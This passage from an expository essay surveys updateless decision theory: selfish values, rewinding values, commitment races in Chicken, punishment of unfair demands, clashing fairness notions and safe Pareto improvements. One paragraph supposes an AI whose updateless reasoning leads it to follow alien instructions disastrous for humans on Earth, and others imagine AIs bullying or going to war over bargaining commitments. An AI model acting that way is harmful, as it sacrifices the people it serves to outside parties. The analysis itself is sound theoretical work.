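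Updateless decision theory avoids this conflict by leaving such values out. Nothing in its utility function $U(w,\pi)$ marks which person in a world is "me". Humans do seem to care about themselves in particular, so Dai regards this as an unsolved problem. In *Where do selfish values come from?*, he considers three designs for a selfish agent:

- It could value only its own perceptions, so that "more pleasure" means more pleasure in whatever it experiences.
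- It could have a fixed utility function that contains a detailed description of itself.
- It could begin by caring about everyone and, at each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made that observation.

The second design is reflectively consistent, but human brains don't contain such a description at birth. A commenter suggested that a pointer might be enough, since "the person this brain belongs to" picks out one individual without describing anyone. Dai holds that agents of the other two designs refuse to pay Omega and would want to rewrite themselves. An agent of the third design stops caring about the self that saw heads when it sees tails, so it behaves just like an agent that updated. *SUDT: A toy decision theory for updateless anthropics* accepts that one can reinterpret updating in this way as a change of utility function, and that its case for paying Omega has to answer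 this.

An agent of the third kind that judged itself by its present values would freeze them and care about its present self from then on. A person might instead decide that letting observations narrow their concern was a mistake, and rewind their values to an earlier point. Rewinding to before the first observation would remove all selfishness. Dai doesn't know whether freezing or rewinding is right, or whether people should keep their inconsistent values because they don't want to become too alien.

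One objection put to DiGiovanni is that agents who foresee selfish successors will often rewrite themselves, so nearly all later agents will descend from ones that stopped updating on who they are. It would be odd if the correct rule were one that hardly any agents follow. DiGiovanni replied that those agents were bound by their predecessors, but he has none, so what is best for him may differ. His reply explains why most agents might follow a different rule, but it leaves open how far back a person who does want to be updateless should go in setting aside what they know.

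### Going back to earlier values

Dai imagines someone who resolves that, if they ever become convinced of updatelessness, they will adopt it from the standpoint they had when they made the resolution. Once convinced, they could equally reason that they would have made the same resolution at fifteen, had they known about the idea, and adopt it from that earlier standpoint instead. Another commenter asked whether anyone would want their ten-year-old self to have such power over them.

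Most work on updateless agents avoids this difficulty by assuming that an agent's preferences never change. Ngo finds the assumption suspicious in UDT 2, where an agent returns to an earlier state of belief to choose a policy but judges policies by its present utility function. If it goes back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is, it is unclear how it would know what it cares about. He first thought that the earlier self might choose a policy that takes the later utility function as an input. But to compare such policies, the earlier self would have to add up how well each one satisfies many different possible values, and there is no standard exchange rate between those values.

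Ngo therefore has the agent go back to its earlier preferences as well, including any about how its values should develop. The earlier self then picks both a policy and a method for forming later values. It might instruct the later self to change what it wants, which Ngo thinks is no stranger than instructing it to change what it does. He compares a commitment to a part of the mind that still votes on decisions but no longer learns. For example, someone who flies into a rage when mistreated is harder to mistreat, even if the rage often does them no good.

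A critic replied that an agent that treats its future values as unknown too will sacrifice itself to versions of itself that want easy things. Ngo answered with a trade between two agents whose values never change. One wants paperclips and the other wants lollipops, and they are equally likely to be in a world where paperclips are easy to make or one where lollipops are. Suppose each agent's resources can make 100 of the easy item or 10 of the hard one. Alone, each agent expects 55 of the item it wants. If they agree that whichever agent wants the easy item gets both agents' resources, each expects 100. An updateless paperclip-maker that finds itself in the lollipop world therefore gives all its resources to the lollipop-maker.

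Ngo sees little difference between this and giving way to a possible self whose wants are easier to satisfy. He doesn't think an agent should accept every such deal, and says it would be "nuts" to surrender one's resources to a pain-maximizer just because pain is easier to produce than pleasure. In the paperclip case, each agent's values are fixed, and each gains from the agreement by those values. An agent whose values change has to choose which values to judge the agreement by, and its earlier and later selves may disagree about that choice.

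The disagreement has practical consequences if an AI's goal refers to its circumstances. Suppose that many AIs run the same program, with the goal of promoting the welfare of "the world I'm from", and that a million times as many run on an alien planet as on Earth. The aliens will build a utopia worth 1 unit on their planet if the program's policy is to follow certain instructions. Following them on Earth would be disastrous for humans, but if the AI on Earth ignored them, it could build a utopia worth 10 units. If the AI evaluates policies without taking into account which planet it is on, following the instructions has an expected value of about 1 and ignoring them about 0.00001, so it follows them even on Earth.

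One proposed remedy is for the AI to update on what its goal refers to and remain updateless about everything else. When it wakes on Earth, it learns that "the world I'm from" means Earth and stops working for the aliens. The same rule would help the AI that kept making rainbows after learning that people love puppies. But an AI that follows this rule gives up trades it would have wanted before it knew which world it would serve. The rule also requires a boundary between learning about one's goal and learning about the world, which is hard to draw when only the product of probability and utility affects the agent's choices.

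In one version of Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts 1,000 dollars in a transparent box and 10 dollars in a closed one, but only if it expects the agent to take just one box. An agent with this rule might see the 1,000 dollars, conclude that its goal concerns a world where both boxes are full, and take both boxes. The predictor foresees this and leaves both boxes empty.

Nesov describes a looser arrangement for corrigible agents, by which he means agents that look to their surroundings to find out what their goal is. As such an agent learns, it could develop into many different successors, each with its own knowledge and goal. An updateless decision is then like a settlement within a coalition, in which an earlier version of the agent, which knows less, proposes a joint policy for all the successors that still listen to it. A successor can leave the coalition by no longer listening, and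 Nesov suggests this as a natural limit on how updateless the agent is.

Whether such a coalition would pay Omega depends on when its members may leave. A successor that cares only about its own branch will leave after seeing tails if it can. If successors have to decide before they see the coin, they will stay. But a successor's goal may depend on what it sees, so it may have to decide before it knows which goal it will have.

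## What happens when such agents bargain

The successors in Nesov's coalition all descend from one agent, which can propose a joint policy for them. Two agents that developed separately have no common ancestor to do this. They may want different things and start from different priors, and each may know enough about the other to guess how it would respond to a threat.

When others guess what an agent would do, its payoff in one situation can depend on what it would have done in another, and updating can then leave the agent worse off. Most of the examples so far needed Omega for this, but in bargaining, any rival that predicts the agent somewhat better than chance is enough. If Alice's policy ignores what she learns about Bob, he can't win concessions from her by taking a hard line, but she also can't yield in response once he has taken one.

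### Racing to commit

Suppose Alice and Bob play Chicken, and each can reason about what the other will do. The payoffs below, with Alice's first, extend the earlier ones to both drivers. Each loses half a unit if both swerve.

| | Bob swerves | Bob dares |
|---|---|---|
| Alice swerves | −0.5, −0.5 | −1, 0 |
| Alice dares | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes how two such agents can talk themselves into a crash. In this game the reasoning goes as follows:

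1. If Alice waits until she knows Bob's plan, and he has bound himself to dare, her best reply is to swerve. She gets −1.
2. Bob can work this out. By binding himself before she decides, he gets 0, when he would have got −0.5 had they both held back.
3. Alice can work out that Bob has this incentive. If she goes on thinking about him, she may discover that he has already bound himself, and then she will swerve. So she would rather bind herself now, before she finds out.
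4. Bob reasons about Alice in the same way. Each commits in ignorance of the other, and they crash.

"Before" here refers to how much each agent has learned about the other when it commits, not to clock time. Suppose Bob settles his policy on Monday after predicting Alice's, and she settles hers on Friday without considering his. Alice has still moved first, because Bob's policy responds to hers.

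Let $d$ be the probability Alice gives to Bob's having bound himself to dare. If she binds herself too, she crashes when he is committed and wins when he isn't, so she expects $-10d$. If she waits, she gets −1 when he is committed and −0.5 when they both hold back. Binding herself looks better when

$$-10d>-d-0.5(1-d), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad d<\tfrac{1}{19}.$$

Suppose Alice knows little about Bob and guesses that $d$ is 0.02. She expects −0.2 from binding herself and −0.51 from waiting, so she binds herself. If Bob predicts this and adapts, she gets 0. Had she investigated him first, she might have found him committed and settled for −1. But if Bob also guesses 0.02, they both bind themselves and get −10 each.

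Kokotajlo limits the claim to agents that look only at the expected consequences of their acts and ignore how a situation came about. Such agents are bullies, because they threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to any credible threat already in place. He compares becoming updateless to making a great many commitments at once. He isn't certain that the problem is serious and doesn't claim that disaster is the default outcome. He once resolved to be updateless from then on, and was later glad that he had no way to bind himself to that resolution.

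### Two policies, two priors

A reader of Kokotajlo's post pointed out that a commitment is useless unless the other side learns of it. In a game of Chicken, if Bob might throw out his steering wheel, Alice can put on a blindfold so that she won't see him do it. If both wear blindfolds, neither has a reason to throw out the wheel.

An updateless Alice can watch Bob and still get the same protection by adopting a policy that prescribes the same act whatever he does. She still has to decide which act. DiGiovanni points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that two updateless agents who both ignore each other's demands are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken. The inequality above then applies unchanged, with $d$ as the prior probability that the other driver's policy is to dare.

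| Alice's probability that Bob dares | Bob's probability that Alice dares | Result | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | both dare | −10, −10 |
| 2% | 50% | Alice dares, Bob swerves | 0, −1 |
| 50% | 50% | both swerve | −0.5, −0.5 |

In every row, each driver follows the policy that is best by their own prior. They could do fairly well if each knew how likely the other was to dare. For example, if both dared one time in 19, neither could gain by changing, and they would crash once in 361 games on average. But nothing guarantees that each driver's prior will match how likely the other is to dare.

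Soto made this argument in 2024 against the common claim that conflict between superintelligent AIs won't be a problem because they will all be updateless. Updateless agents with different priors fix different policies, and these may clash even though each agent chose well given its own prior. Two updateless drivers whose policies are to dare regardless will drive on even when they see each other coming, whereas updateful drivers could avoid the crash if either saw the other in time. Soto thinks it less likely than not that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, or that they would readily coordinate without falling into commitment races.

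The argument weakens if Alice treats her own choice as evidence about Bob's. The relevant $d$ is then the probability that he dares given that she does. If Bob is an exact copy of her, this is close to 1, so she won't dare. DiGiovanni doubts that this will help many real agents, because even agents who follow the same decision theory would need to model the problem alike and notice the same evidence about each other for their choices to be linked.

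Open-minded updatelessness helps with some clashes. If Alice insists on daring only because she never thought of tossing a coin to settle the matter, she can rebuild her prior once she thinks of it. According to DiGiovanni, this fixes commitments that are merely ill-considered. It doesn't help when Alice has thought of the coin and still expects to do better by daring.

### Does the agent have to avoid information?

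Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant was a reply to this argument. Soto agreed and admitted that calling updateless agents "scared" of information had been something of a caricature.

The remaining disagreement is about what the policy should prescribe. Alice can look at Bob's steering wheel under any policy. The policy "swerve if he has thrown it out" saves her from crashing but rewards him for throwing it out. "Dare regardless" removes the reward but makes her crash into any Bob who threw it out without considering her. Which policy is better depends on how probable she thought each kind of Bob was, and Soto knows of no convincing reason to expect most agents to agree on that. Yudkowsky's reply therefore shows that updateless agents needn't stay ignorant, but not that their policies will be compatible.

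Yudkowsky also expects superintelligent agents to be clever enough to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone. Soto objects that cleverness helps less with some tasks than with others. For example, a Go player who improves will beat humans more easily but will have no better chance against a copy of itself. As agents become more capable, they get better at coordinating and also at tricking each other into accepting a smaller share. Their ability to coordinate could grow faster, but Soto regards this as an assumption that needs its own defence.

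### Choosing without peeking

Demski had reached a similar conclusion in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019). An updateless agent has an advantage over updateful rivals that can learn its policy, since it can bully them or refuse to be bullied. When two updateless agents meet, each must in effect decide without seeing the other's decision.

An equilibrium is a combination of policies in which neither player gains by changing their own. Chicken has one in which Alice dares and Bob swerves, and another with the roles reversed. To know which one they are in, the players need some way to predict each other. In most accounts, players reach an equilibrium by learning from repeated play, real or imagined. An updateful agent can draw on past experience of similar rivals, but an updateless agent has decided how to use that experience before having any, so it is less able to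 tell which equilibrium it is in.

According to the folk theorem of game theory, roughly, a huge range of outcomes can be equilibria when players meet repeatedly, including very bad ones. Learning may therefore help agents coordinate, but it doesn't ensure that the outcome will be good.

Demski describes an updateless agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game while also understanding how everyone will react. Two such agents end up in "a race to make the most uninformed decision". A policy is harder to choose than a single act, and a policy for choosing policies is harder still, but the race gives each agent less time to choose. The agents also lack a common prior. People's assumptions agree fairly well in practice because they have learned from much the same world. If both agents set aside what they have learned, they lose the main reason to expect their priors to be similar.

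More computing power doesn't necessarily help either. In the discussion of Demski's essay, a reader defined a program that swerves unless it can prove that its opponent will swerve. Dai asked what a human should do against a version powerful enough to simulate the human. Dai would dare, reasoning that the program would predict this and swerve. The program loses because it treats its prediction of the human's move as a fixed fact and responds to it. To avoid this, it would have to be updateless about its own calculations, with the difficulties that brings.

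Some programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other. One design cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and two copies of it cooperate with each other. Demski interprets this design as a simple learner that cooperates as long as cooperation has held up in its reasoning so far. But both players in that game prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to reach it. As DiGiovanni stresses, bargainers may agree that a crash is the worst outcome and still insist on different ways of avoiding it.

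Demski concluded that agents probably need to update on some mathematics to predict each other, but still thought it wise to be updateless about observations, and was uncomfortable treating the two so differently. One suggestion was to have agents learn which cases call for updateless behaviour, in the hope that priors built from experience would match better than those chosen in ignorance.

### Making a hard line unprofitable

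A commenter on Soto's post proposed a policy for Chicken in which Alice first offers Bob a joint policy, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves. The coin toss gives each of them an expected payoff of −0.5. If she finds that he has committed to daring, she dares with a small probability $x$, chosen so that his expected payoff is lower than the coin toss would have given him.

Write $W$ for Bob's payoff when Alice gives way, $F$ for his payoff from the fair arrangement, and $C$ for his payoff when they clash. Binding himself leaves him worse off than the fair arrangement when

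$$(1-x)W+xC<F, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x>\frac{W-F}{W-C}.$$

With $W=0$, $F=-0.5$ and $C=-10$, Alice must dare more than one time in 20. If she dares 6 per cent of the time, Bob expects −0.6 from binding himself, which is worse than $F$. She must choose randomly, and Bob must be unable to predict the result. Otherwise he could bind himself only when she is going to swerve.

Yudkowsky had used the same reasoning in reply to Kokotajlo. Suppose two players can divide 10 dollars, an even split is fair, and one demands 6 or else both get nothing. Yudkowsky would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the demand yields just under 5 dollars on average. The formula gives the same answer, with a required chance of refusal of $(6-5)/(6-0)=1/6$. The demander doesn't gain by committing earlier, because the response doesn't depend on who committed first.

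The policy costs Alice something whenever she has to use it. Against a Bob who has bound himself, daring 6 per cent of the time gives her

$$0.06\times(-10)+0.94\times(-1)=-1.54,$$

compared with −1 for swerving. Soto asked why she would want to do this once she knows that Bob will dare, unless she values fairness for its own sake. Derek Parfit discussed a similar case in 1984. You and I share an island, and you enslave me by threatening to blow it up with a bomb. I escape by making myself into someone who always ignores threats. One day you forget this and threaten to explode the bomb unless I hand over a coconut. I refuse, and we both die. Parfit held that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to act on it, which is the same division between act and policy that compatibilists make about paying Omega.

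Judged as a policy, the threat of a small chance of a crash can be worth its cost. Suppose every rival knows Alice's policy, and a share $b$ of them will dare whatever it is, like the crazy predictor. If she always yields, everyone dares and she gets −1. If she punishes at 6 per cent, the others accept the coin toss, and she expects

$$-0.5(1-b)-1.54b.$$

This is better than −1 unless $b$ is above about 48 per cent, whereas always daring is worse than yielding once $b$ exceeds 10 per cent. But when $b$ is below about 6 per cent, always daring is better than both alternatives, because everyone else swerves. So if Alice only maximizes expected utility under her prior, she may still choose to bully.

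Whether punishment deters such bullies depends on how they expect other drivers to respond. Suppose Bob must bind himself before he learns whom he will meet, and that a share $y$ of other drivers would yield while the rest would punish him by daring 6 per cent of the time. He expects $-0.6(1-y)$ if he binds himself and $-0.5$ if he offers everyone the coin toss, so binding himself is the better choice if more than one driver in six would yield. If the punishers dared 20 per cent of the time, it would be the better choice only if more than three in four would yield, but a punisher would then expect to lose 2.8 instead of 1.54 each time they punished a bully.

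DiGiovanni objects more generally that a policy of making fair demands and resisting unfair ones solves the problem only if nearly everyone adopts it, or if the other side chooses its policy in response. Alice can't assume that Bob will choose his policy in response to hers. She refuses to let her policy depend on his so that he can't exploit her, and he may refuse for the same reason.

### Different ideas of fairness

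Punishment also depends on the players agreeing on what to punish. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each resolve to retaliate heavily against bullying. One defines bullying as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give. The other uses the rival Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, each finds the other's demand unfair, and their commitments force them into a war.

Soto raised the same difficulty about the mixed strategy. Bob could adopt a policy of punishing Alice more the further her idea of fairness is from his, hoping that she will adjust. Yudkowsky denied that sufficiently smart agents would compete this way, and expected them to choose policies that give nobody a reason to try to outdo them. Soto answered that this is itself a view about fairness, and that nothing so far shows most agents would share it.

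Yudkowsky proposed a partial remedy in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Two players, Alice and Bob, face four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They get 12 each if both cooperate throughout and 8 each if both defect throughout. Bob offers to cooperate in three rounds if Alice cooperates in all four, which would give her 9 and him 14. She should refuse, because otherwise everyone who can predict her will make the same offer.

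But suppose Bob sincerely believes that 11 for Alice and 13 for himself is fair. Yudkowsky would have Alice accept an outcome of 10 for her and 11 for him. Bob gets less than the 12 she considers fair for him, so he gains nothing by having a different idea of fairness. Alice also gets less than the 11 he considers fair for her. Both still get more than 8. Each player can prepare a series of such concessions, each worse for the other player than the last, and they settle where the two series meet. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes the idea by giving each player a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited.

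One reader suggested that each player receive what the *other* considers fair for them. Here Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, which is better for both. Another reader noticed that Bob's 12 then depends only on Alice's idea of fairness, so he could claim that she deserves almost nothing without lowering his own payoff. Yudkowsky's version gives up some value so that making a larger claim lowers a player's own payoff.

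An agent may still decline to take part in such a procedure. DiGiovanni considers an agent that is confident its rival would back down without the procedure. Agreeing to it would make disagreement less harmful, and the rival might then demand more. The rival could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

Yudkowsky later acknowledged a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to resolve, and said he had been describing properties that a solution should have. Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, is less sure that a good solution exists even in theory. The outcome might be a messy mix of racing and trading, as each agent tries to make clever commitments quickly.

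### Making the crash less costly

Some later work tries to reduce the damage when demands conflict, without settling which demands are fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents negotiate that leaves each of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. For instance, Alice and Bob might agree that if both dare, they will brake at the last moment and lose 3 each instead of 10. If they otherwise choose exactly as before, neither can end up worse off.

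The condition that they choose as before is essential. With a crash costing only 3, daring looks better than swerving whenever

$$-3d>-0.5-0.5d, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad d<\tfrac{1}{5},$$

where the limit used to be 1/19. Drivers who take the agreement into account will therefore dare more often. To keep the benefit, they must go on choosing as though a crash still cost 10, and each must be able to trust the other to do so. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study safe Pareto improvements based on commitments that others can verify after the event.

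DiGiovanni thinks safe Pareto improvements are the closest that greater capability comes to solving bargaining problems, but not a complete solution. Alice and Bob would also have to fix policies that allow the agreement. If both rush to commit before either has thought of braking, their policies may rule the agreement out.
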